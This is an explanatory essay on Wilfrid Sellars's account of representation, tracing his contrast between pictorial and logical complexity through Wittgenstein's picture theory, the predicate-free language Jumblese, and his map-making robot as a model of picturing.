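# Pictorial and logical complexity in the states of animals and neural networks

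## Two ways a representation can be complex

Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) was an American philosopher who developed a theory of representation as part of his attempt to show how thought and meaning fit into the world that the natural sciences describe. He held that a state of a person or an animal can represent its surroundings roughly as a map does, with parts that stand for objects and an arrangement that corresponds to how those objects are. A state can also represent the way many sentences do, with the help of logical words such as "not", "or" and "if". The difference matters for what creatures without language can think, whether perception resembles a picture, and how to describe the internal states of trained neural networks. Sellars approached the last question in 1960 by imagining a robot.

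Suppose a valley contains a hill, a wood, a river and one lion. One herder draws a sketch map and puts a small lion on the hill. Another writes, "The lion is on the hill or in the wood, but not at the river."

In each case the ink on the paper is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents the valley. Its content is how it represents the valley to be. The vehicle and its content can differ in almost every respect. For example, a map in black ink can represent a green hill.

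The map has four marks, for the lion, the hill, the wood and the river. The herder's sentence has a noun for each of these, and it also has "or", "but" and "not", which do not stand for anything in the valley. These three words are logical connectives, which form new claims from other claims. ("But" has the same logical meaning here as "and".) In this sentence they connect the claims that the lion is on the hill, that it is in the wood and that it is at the river. Each claim can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and the sentence is true in three of them. If a lion can be in only one of these places at a time, only two of the three remain, one with the lion on the hill and one with it in the wood, and the map fits only the one with the lion on the hill.

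Pictorial complexity comes from the number, character and arrangement of a representation's parts, each of which stands for an object. The first herder can add to it, as long as there is room on the paper, by drawing a second lion, a larger lion to show an adult male, or a herd of buffalo by the river. Logical complexity comes from connectives, such as "if" and "or", or from quantifiers, the words "all" and "some". It can grow without adding objects. "If the lion is not on the hill, it is in the wood" and "The lion is on the hill or in the wood" both concern the lion, the hill and the wood.

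The distinction between pictorial and logical complexity doesn't quite match the one between drawings and words. The sentence "The lion is on the hill" has no logical connective, and a map can have one if a herder draws two lions on it and writes "or" between them.

### The picture theory of the *Tractatus*

Sellars started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), which contains the best-known argument that connectives do not stand for anything. Wittgenstein held that a proposition is a picture of a situation. The elements of a picture stand for objects, and the fact that the elements are related in a certain way represents that the objects are related in a certain way. On his view, a proposition can picture a situation without looking like it. In *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, O'Shea quotes Wittgenstein's comparison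 of a gramophone record, the score, the musical thought and the waves of sound (4.014). The groove in a record looks nothing like a page of notes, but they share a structure, and there is a rule for getting from one to the other.

The theory explains how a representation can be false. Suppose the lion is in fact in the wood. The marks on the herder's map still stand for the lion, the hill and the wood, and only their arrangement is wrong. A theory on which a whole representation simply names a situation has trouble explaining falsehood, because when the representation is false, the situation it is supposed to name doesn't exist.

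It also changes how one thinks about words for relations. Logicians write *aRb* for "*a* bears the relation *R* to *b*". Wittgenstein's view (3.1432) was that the fact that "*a*" stands in a certain relation to "*b*" represents this, although the formula seems to contain three names, one of them for a relation. The herder's map shows this clearly, since it has no mark for "on" and represents that relation by the lion's position on the paper.

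Wittgenstein's "fundamental thought" was that the "logical constants", his term for signs such as "not" and "or", do not stand for anything (4.0312). One of his reasons was that if "not" named an object, "It is not the case that the lion is not on the hill" would mention something that "The lion is on the hill" leaves out. But the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the pair of negations adds nothing to the subject matter (5.44). A related argument concerns "or" (5.42). "The lion is on the hill or in the wood" makes the same claim as "It is not the case that the lion is both not on the hill and not in the wood", which uses "and" and "not" instead of "or". That would be very odd if each of these words introduced an object of its own.

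Wittgenstein concluded that connectives mark operations on propositions. The simplest propositions, which he called elementary, are arrangements of names, and whether any other proposition is true depends only on which elementary ones are true. The count of eight combinations for the lion follows this scheme only loosely, because Wittgenstein required elementary propositions to be independent of one another, and a lion on the hill cannot also be at the river.

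### Three pieces of Sellars

If "or" does not stand for anything, something else must give it its meaning. Sellars held that the meaning of any expression, "red" as much as "or", is its role in a system of use. His standard example was the statement "'Rot', in German, means red". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he took this statement to classify the German word by its function, though it looks like a report of a relation between a word and a colour. He invented dot quotation to express this. A •red• is any expression, in any language, that has the role "red" has in English, so the German statement becomes "'Rot's, in German, are •red•s". In his analysis, "means" is a special form of "is", the "is" of "Fido is a dog".

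The primer at the back of Sellars's *Notre Dame Lectures 1969-1986* explains why the seemingly simpler "'Rot' and 'red' have the same use" can't replace the original statement. Someone who knows neither language could learn that the two words have the same use. The original statement depends on the hearer already being able to use "red", and it uses that ability as a sample.

Sellars divided the uses that make up a role into three kinds. People enter the language when they respond to what they perceive, as in "This is red". They leave it when they act on what they have resolved to do. They move within it when they go from one piece of language to another, mainly by inference. Some of these inferences depend only on logical form, but Sellars also gave weight to material inferences, such as the step from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", which depend on what the particular words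 mean. Rules govern these moves, so a speaker can make them correctly or incorrectly. Sellars called the meaning that a state has through such a role "signifying".

On this account an •or• is whatever its users treat in the way English speakers treat "or". English speakers infer "The lion is on the hill or in the wood" from "The lion is on the hill". Given "The lion is on the hill or in the wood" and "The lion is not on the hill", they conclude that it is in the wood. The sign can have any shape, just as a bishop in chess can be made of any material. Sellars extended the point to thoughts, which he conceived as inner episodes with roles modelled on those of speech. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) he remarked that many would already identify thoughts with events in the brain that work, as O'Shea quotes him, "along the lines of a calculating machine". Evidence that a brain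 state is a connective therefore has to concern what the state does rather than its shape.

The second piece is nominalism, in Sellars's case the view that there are no properties over and above particular things. There are red tomatoes, but no further entity, redness, that they share. He allowed talk of redness or triangularity but held that it is covertly about language, so that "Redness is a quality" amounts to "•Red•s are predicates", a predicate being the part of a sentence that says what something is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he applied the idea to predication itself. To call a tomato red is to give its name a feature that serves as a counterpart to the tomato's colour, rather than to link the tomato to an abstract entity. In English we do this by writing "is red" next to the name, and Sellars devised Jumblese, a language without predicates, to show that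 it could be done another way. Nominalism matters here because it answers the objection that a representation with no predicate leaves out one of the things it is supposed to be about. That objection assumes that "red" names an entity, redness, which nominalism denies.

Sellars also rejected what he called the Myth of the Given. Many philosophers since Descartes have held that merely having a sensation is enough for knowing what sensation one has. On this view, a person who senses a red patch thereby knows that the sensation is of red, and can build other knowledge on it. McDowell's (2019) *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?* identifies the target as traditional empiricism, which holds that experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. Sellars objected that knowing even that a patch is red requires the ability to classify it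 as red, which sensing does not supply. In 1956 he went further and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, held that all awareness is a linguistic affair. By 1981 he was calling the idea of pre-linguistic awareness "perfectly intelligible", so either he had changed his mind or he meant more than one kind of awareness.

If, as this argument holds, having a mental state does not reveal its nature, then a person cannot discover by introspection whether seeing is picture-like or whether thoughts contain an inner "not". The feeling that perception is like a picture is then as weak a piece of evidence as the feeling that one thinks in words. O'Shea reads the real purpose of the 1956 essay as leaving room for scientific theories of mind in this way.

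### Where Sellars draws the contrast

This report uses "pictorial complexity" and "logical complexity" to reconstruct a contrast that Sellars drew in more than one set of terms. The argument doesn't depend on whether he ever used the two phrases as a pair.

One version of the contrast lies in the scope of Wilfrid Sellars's theory of picturing, which he set out in "Truth and 'Correspondence'" (1962) and the fifth chapter of *Science and Metaphysics* (1968). Picturing is his name for a causally produced mapping between representations and objects, and he did not regard it as a kind of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only atomic statements of fact can picture, meaning those with no connectives or quantifiers. Wittgenstein draws the line less firmly in the *Tractatus*, where a compound proposition is still a picture of reality even though its connectives depict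 nothing.

The other version fits the labels more closely and comes from Sellars's *Mental Events* (1981). Sellars asked what kinds of system can represent an environment, and he distinguished "Aristotelian" systems, which contain explicit logical operators and quantifiers or something equivalent, from "Humean" ones, which move from one state to another by association. A Humean system still maps its surroundings and draws something like inferences, but it has no element that functions as "or".

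### Predicates, connectives and propositional content

Using "non-logical", "non-linguistic" and "non-propositional" interchangeably to describe the herder's map conflates three questions: whether a representation has predicates, whether it has connectives, and whether it has propositional content. Propositional content can be true or false, such as *that the lion is on the hill*. The answers can differ for the same representation, as a few simple cases show.

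| Representation | Has a predicate? | Has a connective? | Can be true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Leo", alone on a page | No | No | No |
| The map with the lion on the hill | No | No | Yes |
| The same map with a stroke across it that means "not so" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Leo is tawny" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Leo is not tawny" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the disputed one. Some philosophers reserve "propositional" for contents structured like a sentence, with a subject and a predicate. On that usage the map lacks propositional content simply by definition. A better reason to doubt that its content is propositional is that a sentence is usually just true or false, whereas a map that puts the lion ten metres too far east is slightly inaccurate, and it is not obvious that accuracy by degrees is the same thing as truth. Still, the herder who relies on the map can be wrong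 about where the lion is, and that is enough for the map's content to count as propositional in the sense used here.

Sellars held that a representation can have content without having a predicate. His main thesis in *Mental Events* was that pre-linguistic systems lack subjects and predicates but share with language "the duality of the functions of referring and characterizing". The lion mark refers to the lion, and its place on the paper characterizes the lion as being on the hill. One mark performs both functions, whereas English uses a separate word or phrase for each. Sellars called this separation superficial from the standpoint of these functions.

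He was less willing to separate predicates from connectives. In the same paper, he wrote that having distinct subjects and predicates "makes possible degrees of sophistication which would otherwise be impossible", and O'Shea gives negation and quantification as examples. The map with a stroke across it suggests both why he thought so and why the claim needs an argument. If the map also shows buffalo at the river, the stroke negates only the whole combination, and the reader cannot tell which animals are out of place. To negate one part, the map-maker needs a way to apply "not" to that part alone. "Every lion is on the hill" is harder still to express. In English, we can replace a lion's name with "every lion" and keep "is on the hill". On the map, only the lion's position puts it on the hill, and rubbing out the lion removes that too. The map-maker would need a new kind of mark that can occupy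 a position without standing for any particular lion. Nothing shows that such a mark is impossible, so logical complexity may be awkward, but not impossible, to achieve without predicates.

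## Jumblese, a language without predicates

In *Naming and Saying*, Sellars (1962) adopted Wittgenstein's picture theory. Wittgenstein's remark about *aRb* concerned relations, where there are at least two names to arrange. Sellars also needed a way to say that a single object is green or tawny. In Jumblese, his imaginary language, a writer shows what an object is like by the style in which its name is written, and how objects are related by the way their names are arranged.

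Suppose that italics mean "tawny" and that putting one name above another means that the first animal is heavier. *Leo* by itself is then a complete Jumblese sentence, which we would translate as "Leo is tawny". Writing Leo's name above Elsa's makes another sentence, "Leo is heavier than Elsa". Sellars noted that the choice of which way of writing names stands for which quality or relation is conventional. Many atlases use this method in a small way when they print the names of large cities in large type.

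Sellars put the idea more generally in *Science and Metaphysics* (1968). In a passage that O'Shea quotes, he writes that we say how objects are by "inscribing or uttering the corresponding referring expressions in a certain manner". The word "uttering" implies that people could speak Jumblese too. They might say Leo's name in a low voice to mean that he is tawny. By the time of *Naturalism and Ontology* (1979), Sellars was comparing names of this kind with the marks on a map. *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (Koons and Sachs, 2022) discusses his example of a circle that stands for the city of Urbana. The circle's size gives the population and its position gives the distance and direction from Chicago, information that English would need a name and several predicates to convey.

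### Translating a sentence into Jumblese

A longer example comes from O'Shea, who starts with the English sentence "The red and triangular object a is larger than the blue square b." In the notation of predicate logic it becomes

Ra & Ta & Bb & Sb & aLb

where *R* means "is red", *T* "is triangular", *B* "is blue", *S* "is square" and *L* "is larger than". The formula has five atomic clauses and uses "and" four times to join them. Each of the two names occurs three times.

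The translation needs a convention for each of the five predicates. In O'Shea's version, italics mean that an object is red, bold type that it is blue, a capital letter that it is triangular, and Fraktur, a German black-letter script, that it is square. To say that one object is larger than another, the writer puts their names side by side, with the larger object's name on the left.

| Clause | What the writer does | Result |
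|---|---|---|
| aLb | Puts a's name to the left of b's | ab |
| Ra | Puts a's name in italics | 𝑎b |
| Ta | Makes a's name a capital | 𝐴b |
| Bb | Puts b's name in bold | 𝐴𝐛 |
| Sb | Changes b's name to Fraktur | 𝐴𝖇 |

The last result translates the whole sentence. The formula has fifteen signs, and the Jumblese sentence has two, both of them names.

Each predicate became a feature of a name or of the pair of names. In the formula, each clause has to name its objects again, so the clauses need the four "and"s to join them. In Jumblese, a single letter can be italic, a capital and to the left of another letter all at once, so the three clauses about the object a share one mark. The reader takes everything the writer has done to the names as part of the claim, so no "and" is needed. Similarly, anyone who writes two English sentences one after the other asserts both without joining them.

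The order of the clauses disappears as well. Five clauses can be ordered in 120 ways, which gives 120 different but logically equivalent formulas, all with the same translation.

Jumblese has no sign for "and", but it keeps some of the inferences that "and" allows in English. Someone who accepts 𝐴𝖇 can infer that a is red and write 𝑎 by itself, just as an English speaker can go from "a is red and triangular" to "a is red". In Jumblese, the inference consists of leaving features out. If the meaning of an expression is its role, as Sellars held, then part of the meaning of "and" survives in Jumblese.

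The example also depends on readers knowing which features of a mark identify the object and which describe it. In O'Shea's account, a bold "b" refers to the object b by being "b"-shaped and characterizes it as blue by being bold. But a capital "A" and a small "a" have different shapes, and they count as the same name only because users of the language treat them that way. Someone who did not know the language could not tell from the marks 𝐴𝖇 alone that they concern two objects, much less that one of them is red.

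Sellars read the *Tractatus* as implying that basic qualities come in families, such as the colours, and this suggests an improvement to O'Shea's conventions. Under those conventions, a writer can put a name in bold italics, which would mean that the object is both red and blue. Using the colour of the ink to stand for the colour of the object would prevent this, because nobody can print the whole of a letter in red ink and in blue ink at once.

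Koons and Sachs give a shorter example, "The red tomato is on top of the brown table", which they translate by writing "tomato" in bold above "table" in italics. (Bold means "red" here, whereas O'Shea used it for "blue", but the difference doesn't matter.) This example isn't entirely free of predicates, since in English "tomato" is a word for a kind of thing. In a strict version the tomato would have a proper name, and some further feature of the name would show that it is a tomato. That would soon become impractical, because English has many thousands of predicates and Jumblese would need a distinguishable feature for each. Sellars's claim, as O'Shea puts it, is only that predicates are "in principle dispensable".

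### What Sellars wanted from Jumblese

Sellars wanted to show that predicates do not have to name properties. The opposing view is platonic realism. *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds* (O'Shea, 2017) describes it as the belief that universals such as justice and triangularity exist independently of our thought and language, and are not reducible to the particular things that have them. In the classical version, universals exist outside space and time, and physical causes do not affect them.

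One reason for believing in universals comes from grammar. In the sentence "a is red", the name "a" stands for an object. It is natural to suppose that "red" also stands for something, the property redness, and that the sentence describes a relation between the object and the property, which philosophers call exemplification.

In *Naming and Saying*, Sellars compared two accounts of the simplest facts. He attributed one to the philosopher Gustav Bergmann, who held that such a fact contains at least one particular thing and a universal, connected by exemplification. Sellars defended the other, on which the fact contains only particular things, and argued that this was also Wittgenstein's view. For example, on Bergmann's account the fact that a is below b has three constituents, a, b and the relation of being below, and exemplification connects them. On Sellars's account it has only a and b,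 which are connected by one being below the other.

Bergmann's account faces an old difficulty, which the British philosopher F. H. Bradley made famous in 1893. If a needs exemplification to connect it with redness, we can ask what connects a, redness and exemplification. A second connecting relation would raise the same question, and so on without end. Bergmann answered that exemplification is a special kind of tie, a "nexus", that connects things without itself needing to be connected to them. Sellars pointed out in a note that, strictly speaking, Bergmann would need one such tie for facts about a single object, another for facts about two objects, and so on.

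Jumblese removes the grammatical reason for accepting any of this. O'Shea's two letters convey that a is red, but neither is a name of redness. If a language can express this fact without naming redness, then the English word "red" is no evidence that the fact has redness as a constituent.

Sellars was willing to let people say that a exemplifies redness. He called exemplification "quasi-semantical" and treated the statement as he treated "Redness is a quality", as amounting to the claim that •red• is true of a. O'Shea illustrates the same strategy with lionhood. A nominalist would explain lionhood by how people use the word "lion" to classify particular lions, without supposing that they are aware of anything besides the lions.

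The same goes for thoughts. In one of its two formulations, Sellars's "psychological nominalism" is the thesis that human thought can be explained without relations between minds and abstract entities. Jumblese shows how this could work for a simple thought. If a person can think that a is red by having an inner counterpart of 𝑎, then the thought does not require contact with redness. This mattered to Sellars as a naturalist because it is hard to see how a brain could be in contact with something outside space and time.

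Koons and Sachs connect the argument with Sellars's theory of picturing. If "red" stood for redness, predicates might become pictures of properties, and the mapping would need universals in the world. With a styled name, the mapping pairs one object with another, such as a bold word with a red tomato.

### Whether a style is a predicate in disguise

An obvious objection is that italics in O'Shea's Jumblese do exactly what "is red" does in English, so Jumblese does have predicates and Sellars has only made them harder to see.

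This is partly right, since the italics do characterize the object as red. But "predicate" can mean either this function or a separate expression that performs it, and Jumblese lacks only the separate expression. A writer can copy "is red" onto a slip of paper by itself, but cannot write italics without a letter or word to italicize. On the slip, "is red" looks like a detached label, which encourages readers to ask what it labels. Italics do not prompt that question, or at least not as easily.

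The objector can reply that the difference is only one of layout. Suppose Jumblese speakers replace the italics with a small curl at the end of the name. Their grandchildren write the curl slightly apart, and later generations make it more elaborate, until it has the shape "is red" and they are writing English. If the curl is now a predicate, it is hard to say when it became one, so it may have been one all along.

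Sellars could accept the whole story and draw the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of predication explains that, on his view, the English words also work by giving the name a feature, that of standing next to "is red". English would then be a wordier form of Jumblese. The story establishes only that the function stays the same throughout, which leaves open whether it is the function of a name.

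"Leo, tawniness" is a list of two names, and it makes no claim. To turn the list into a sentence, a writer has to do something with the names, such as putting them in a significant order. Adding a third name doesn't help, because "Leo, exemplification, tawniness" is just a longer list. The realist therefore has to allow that some feature of a sentence helps it make a claim without naming anything. Once we allow this, the style in which Leo's name is written can be that feature, and we never need the name "tawniness".

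I think this shows that the realist's extra name is unnecessary, but not that there is nothing for it to name. A realist can accept Jumblese and say that the letter's being italic represents that a exemplifies redness. She can also point out that the conventions of Jumblese rely on styles that many letters share, and that a shared style looks very much like a universal. O'Shea similarly asks in a note whether Sellars's nominalism brings in universals "of a specifically linguistic kind", and he leaves the question open. Sellars could reply, as he did about "red", that there are italic letters but no further entity, italicness. This reply is consistent, but it assumes nominalism and so gives a realist no new reason to become a nominalist. Jumblese defeats the argument from grammar, but other arguments for universals, such as those that start from what red things have in common, need separate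 answers.

### Adding connectives to Jumblese

"Or" and "not" don't disappear in the translation as easily as the four uses of "and" did, and two of O'Shea's conventions are enough to show why. Italics mean "red", a capital means "triangular", and a plain small letter leaves both properties unspecified. There are four possibilities for a, and the table shows which of them each sentence allows.

| Sentence | Red and triangular | Red, not triangular | Triangular, not red | Neither |
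|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 𝑎 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 𝐴 | Yes | No | No | No |
| "a is red or triangular" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "a is not red" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four rows are all the ways to write a's name with these two features, and none of them matches either of the last two rows. Bold type cannot express only that a is not red, because bold means "blue", and a thing that is not red could also be green or yellow.

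Speakers could invent a new style for a claim they were missing, such as underlining for "red or triangular", but each new style would add only one claim. O'Shea's sentence has five clauses, which have 32 combinations of truth and falsity if we treat them as independent. A claim can be true in any subset of these combinations, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, claims with different truth conditions, too many for anyone to learn a separate style for each.

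A sign for "not" solves the problem, as long as there are brackets to show how much it covers. Jumblese speakers already say "and" by writing things together. With "not", they can say that a is red or triangular by writing "not (not 𝑎, not A)", which denies that a is neither. "If a is red, it is triangular" becomes "not (𝑎, not A)". Speakers can build every connective whose effect depends only on whether the claims it joins are true or false in this way, although they would probably want separate signs for "or" and "if" for convenience.

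The brackets in "Not (𝐴𝖇)" make it deny the combination of all five clauses. It is true in 31 of the 32 cases, so it conveys very little information. To deny only that b is square and assert the rest, a writer has to put "𝐴𝐛, not 𝔟", where b's name appears once in what is asserted and again in what is denied. Jumblese avoids the problem of the map with a stroke across it by letting a writer repeat a name, whereas most maps do not repeat their marks.

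To say "all", speakers need a letter that can be written in different styles, as a name can, but that doesn't stand for any particular object. If "x" is such a letter, "Everything red is triangular" becomes "for all x, if 𝑥 then X". The map-maker needed this kind of mark for "Every lion is on the hill", and it isn't a predicate. Jumblese can therefore have all the connectives and quantifiers of elementary logic without having any predicates. It can also do without connectives and quantifiers, and Sellars later used this simpler form as a model for the states of animals.

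Predicates do make it easier to generalize about qualities. A logician can express "a and b have some quality in common" by putting a variable where the predicate would go, as in "for some *F*, *F*a and *F*b". Jumblese has no predicate for a variable to replace, so its speakers would have to talk about their own writing instead and say that some style is correct for both names. Sellars would not have seen this as much of a problem, because he thought that talk about qualities was already covertly talk about language.

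## Picturing as a mapping between two sets of objects

Readers of Jumblese have to know which style stands for which quality. Sellars also wanted to explain how a state can map its surroundings without a reader to interpret it. In "Being and Being Known" (1960), the essay that introduced picturing, he described a machine that makes a map and is its only user.

### The robot and its tape

Sellars imagined an "anthropoid robot of the future" that emits high-frequency radiation, whose reflections carry information about the structure of the robot's surroundings and its own body. As the robot wanders, it prints what it detects on a tape, in entries such as "lightning at p, t", where *p* is a place and *t* is a time. Sellars put words like "sentence", "observation" and "inference" in quotation marks to signal that he was describing a machine in human terms.

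The robot also prints entries for things it has not detected. Suppose that it has several times printed an entry for lightning and another for thunder one kilometre away and three seconds later. It has never printed "lightning" and then "peace" for that distance and delay. In the passage that Koons and Sachs quote, the robot then prints a generalization:

whenever lightning at p, t; thunder at p + Δp, t + Δt

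The sign Δ means "difference", so in this example Δp is one kilometre and Δt is three seconds. The next time the robot detects a flash, it can print an entry for the thunder before the thunder is detectable.

Suppose a flash comes and no thunder follows. Sellars required the robot's wiring to cancel the generalization when a pair of observations conflicts with it. A single exception is enough, because "whenever" allows none. The robot records the second observation as "peace" rather than "no thunder". It can detect the conflict without a sign for "not", as long as its wiring treats "peace" and "thunder" as incompatible for the same place and time.

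The tape also guides what the robot does. Sellars gave the robot resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A". One might be to go indoors whenever thunder is about to reach it. The robot detects lightning, prints the entry for thunder, applies the resolution and prints "I shall now go indoors". Its wiring then turns the printed words into movement.

Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing* reduces the cycle to three steps: the robot detects features of its surroundings, changes its states in response, and behaves differently because of the change. Sachs stresses that we can explain how well the robot gets around by how well it represents its environment, without first crediting it with thoughts.

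Sachs's *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* recounts that the American psychologist Edward Tolman published an article on "cognitive maps" in 1948, based on experiments with rats in mazes. Tolman argued that associations built up by reward could not fully explain how the rats learned. He proposed that an animal has a map-like model of its surroundings, which it tests against experience and revises. Sellars referred to cognitive maps soon afterwards, about a decade before he described the robot, and he later used "picturing" and "mapping" almost interchangeably. Koons and Sachs suggest that Sellars learned from Tolman's work how a natural science could use Wittgenstein's idea of a picture.

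Unlike an ordinary map, the robot's tape covers time as well as space. Koons and Sachs think it has to, because acting takes time. Urbana and Chicago exist at the same time, but a traveller between them still needs to represent leaving one at a certain time and reaching the other later. Someone who lights a match relies on the match being struck first and lit a moment afterwards, and a map of towns can't show that order.

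### The mapping

Sellars wrote that the robot comes to contain a picture of its environment, and that we should explain this sense of "picture" through "the logic of relations". The idea has a simple formal statement. Let V be a set of representing items, such as marks on a tape, and let O be a set of objects. A function f assigns one object in O to each item in V, and different items get different objects. R is a relation among the objects, and R∗ is a relation among the items. The items match the objects perfectly with respect to R when, for any two items x and y,

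R∗(x, y) if and only if R(f(x), f(y)).

Mathematicians call a mapping of this kind an isomorphism if it also includes every object in O. A richer picture has several relations, each with its own counterpart among the items. Qualities work the same way, except that the counterpart is a feature of a single item, like the italics in Jumblese.

Suppose that a boulder, a tree and a hut stand in a line from north to south, in that order. The robot's tape has three marks, and f assigns the boulder to the first, the tree to the second and the hut to the third. Let R be "is north of" and R∗ be "is nearer the start of the tape than". The first mark is nearer the start than the second and third, and the boulder is north of the tree and the hut. The second mark is nearer the start than the third, and the tree is north of the hut. Neither R nor R∗ holds in the reverse direction for any of these pairs,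 so the match is perfect.

The two relations share a pattern, because each puts three things in a single order, so that whatever comes before the second also comes before the third. The marks don't have to look like their objects, and the relations don't look alike either, since a mark can be near the start of a tape that points in any direction. Philosophers call this shared pattern a second-order resemblance, a resemblance between relations, and Koons and Sachs note that by 1968 Sellars regarded the isomorphism as a relation between two sets of relations. A portrait usually has a first-order resemblance to its sitter as well, because the paint on the cheeks is roughly the colour of the cheeks.

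Wittgenstein had said that one fact pictures another, but Sellars's mapping is between two sets of objects. One set contains what Sellars called natural-linguistic objects, meaning marks and noises considered simply as physical things, and the other contains objects outside language. He had good reason to make this change, because we normally use a sentence to specify a fact, as in "the fact that the tree is north of the hut". If picturing were a relation to facts, the theory would seem to need an account of what sentences mean before it could explain how anything pictures. A mapping between objects, such as ink marks and boulders, avoids this problem.

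### Choosing among many mappings

The formal definition is much too easy to satisfy. Koons and Sachs describe a list of As and a list of Bs with no causal connection between them. Nothing in the lists requires us to match the first A with the first B, and so on down the page, though doing so seems natural. Koons and Sachs conclude that static items have no unique mapping, and that this matching seems natural only because of the observer's habits.

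Three marks can be matched one-to-one with three objects in six ways, and ten marks with ten objects in 3,628,800 ways. The structure of the tape singles out one matching only once we have chosen which relation between the objects to look for. If we choose "is north of", only one of the six matchings turns "is nearer the start than" into that relation. But if the tree is taller than the hut and the hut is taller than the boulder, a different matching turns "is nearer the start than" into "is taller than".

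| | First matching, f | Second matching, g |
|---|---|---|
| First mark | Boulder | Tree |
| Second mark | Tree | Hut |
| Third mark | Hut | Boulder |
| "Is nearer the start of the tape than" corresponds to | "Is north of" | "Is taller than" |

The tape also mirrors a relation under each of the other four matchings. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can take any matching, list the pairs of objects it produces, and treat that list as the relation the tape mirrors. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If picturing required only matching structure, three books on a shelf would picture the boulder, the tree and the hut, as well as any other three things.

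Sellars replied that a pattern on a tape pictures something only together with a "method of projection", a phrase he borrowed from Wittgenstein. For the robot, this method is the way its other components add to the tape, scan it and respond to it, which ultimately depends on the wiring diagram. He offered a distant analogy in the groove of a gramophone record, which pictures the music only in combination with the procedures for making and playing records.

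The three marks illustrate the reply. The robot surveys the valley from north to south and prints a mark whenever a reflection comes back, so the boulder causes the first mark, the tree the second and the hut the third. Later the robot is by the tree, and a resolution requires it to go to the hut. Its wiring compares the second mark with the third and turns the wheels south. The matching f fits both the printing and the steering. On the matching g, the third mark stands for the boulder, although the boulder did not cause that mark and the robot uses it to reach the hut. Nothing in the robot responds to height. No mechanism arranged the books in response to the valley or uses their order to get around in it.

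The same tape can therefore picture different things in different machines. Suppose a second robot surveys the valley from south to north, and its steering is reversed to match. If someone moves the first robot's tape into the second robot, the tape now pictures the boulder as the southernmost of the three objects. The picture was correct in the first robot and is incorrect in the second, although the tape itself has not changed.

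The method of projection consists of the robot's standing tendencies, which Sellars called its "physical habitus", so the robot can make mistakes. Suppose dust on the sensor makes the robot print its boulder mark in response to a tree. If each mark stood for whatever caused it on that occasion, this one would stand for the tree, and the robot could never make a mistake. The mark is a mistake because marks of that kind normally result from boulders, and because the rest of the robot responds to this one as it does to other boulder marks.

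In *Science and Metaphysics*, Sellars required that the objects pictured cause the picture, but thunder that has not happened yet cannot have caused an entry that the robot has already printed. The requirement makes better sense if it applies to the system's general way of making entries, since earlier thunder helped produce the generalization from which the new entry came.

This reply deals with g and the books, but it may not always settle which object a mark is mapped to. The front of the tree, the whole tree and the radiation reflected from it all help produce the second mark. The robot's actions narrow the choice somewhat, since it uses the tape to steer around trees and not around radiation. It is a further question whether a mapping selected by the wiring amounts to content.

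### Picturing and signifying

A sentence in English can picture in the same way as an entry on the tape. When a herder shouts "The lion is on the hill", the lion has helped to cause the shout, and the shout will send other herders down the valley. The sentence pictures as a physical event with these causes and effects. It also signifies, because the shout is an assertion governed by the rules of the language. Anyone who accepts it has to give up "The lion is at the river", and the herder can be asked for reasons. Sellars called such sentences "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces, because they belong to both the order of causes and the order of reasons.

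Sellars separated picturing from signifying partly for historical reasons. Sachs explains that "Being and Being Known" responds to a disagreement about how minds are directed at things. In the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, the senses are directed at particular things and the intellect at universals, whose natures it takes in. Descartes replaced this with a single immaterial power directed at both. Sellars thought that philosophers had confused picturing with signifying, and that this confusion made the intellect seem immaterial. No physical relation seems able both to connect a thought with a lion and to give the thought its meaning, so philosophers who look for a single relation that does both may conclude that it is non-physical. For Sellars, picturing is a physical relation between the thought and the lion. To state what the thought signifies is to classify it by its role, as dot quotation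 does, rather than to relate it to the lion.

He also held that picturing is a necessary condition of signifying. Without picturing, a system of sentences with rules for inferring one from another could be orderly yet have no connection to the world. Koons and Sachs say that a thought with empirical content must vary systematically with the environment and belong to a structure of inferences. On their reading, the structure of inferences gives the thought a content, and the variation makes that content empirical.

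Many philosophers who otherwise follow Sellars think picturing is unnecessary. Jay Rosenberg defended it early on, gave it up for much of his career, and then returned to it. One reason for doubt is that the roles of words already include responses to what speakers perceive, such as saying "This is red" in front of a tomato. Inference would then not be the only constraint on how words are used, and a separate picturing relation might add nothing.

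The best answer is that the rules and the relation belong to two descriptions of the same practice. The rules specify how people ought to respond to, for example, red things. When people follow them, they produce a regular correspondence between noises and things, and this correspondence is picturing. Someone who knew nothing of the rules could in principle discover it. An account of picturing describes, in terms a natural scientist could use, what has to happen for the rules to keep speakers in touch with their surroundings, without adding anything to what "red" means.

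Sachs interprets both notions in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In a simple case of feedback, a thermostat turns on the heating, which changes the temperature, which in turn affects the thermostat. Sachs takes picturing to consist of such cycles between a system and its environment, and signifying to be a way for several such systems to coordinate. The account of picturing fits Sellars's text well. The robot's cancelled generalizations are a form of feedback, and Sellars himself wrote at the end of the essay that cybernetic theory helps explain how patterns in the brain picture the world. The account of signifying is harder to defend, because two robots could exchange tapes by radio and correct each other's entries without following anything we would recognize as a rule of language. Such coordination would extend the picture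 to two machines, but either machine would need something more to signify.

### The statements that picture

Sellars limited picturing to basic statements of fact, such as "The lion is on the hill" or "lightning at p, t". Koons and Sachs also report his claim that the maps involved in picturing contain only descriptive vocabulary. These limits exclude negations, disjunctions and generalizations. They also exclude the robot's resolutions, since "shall" expresses an intention rather than a description.

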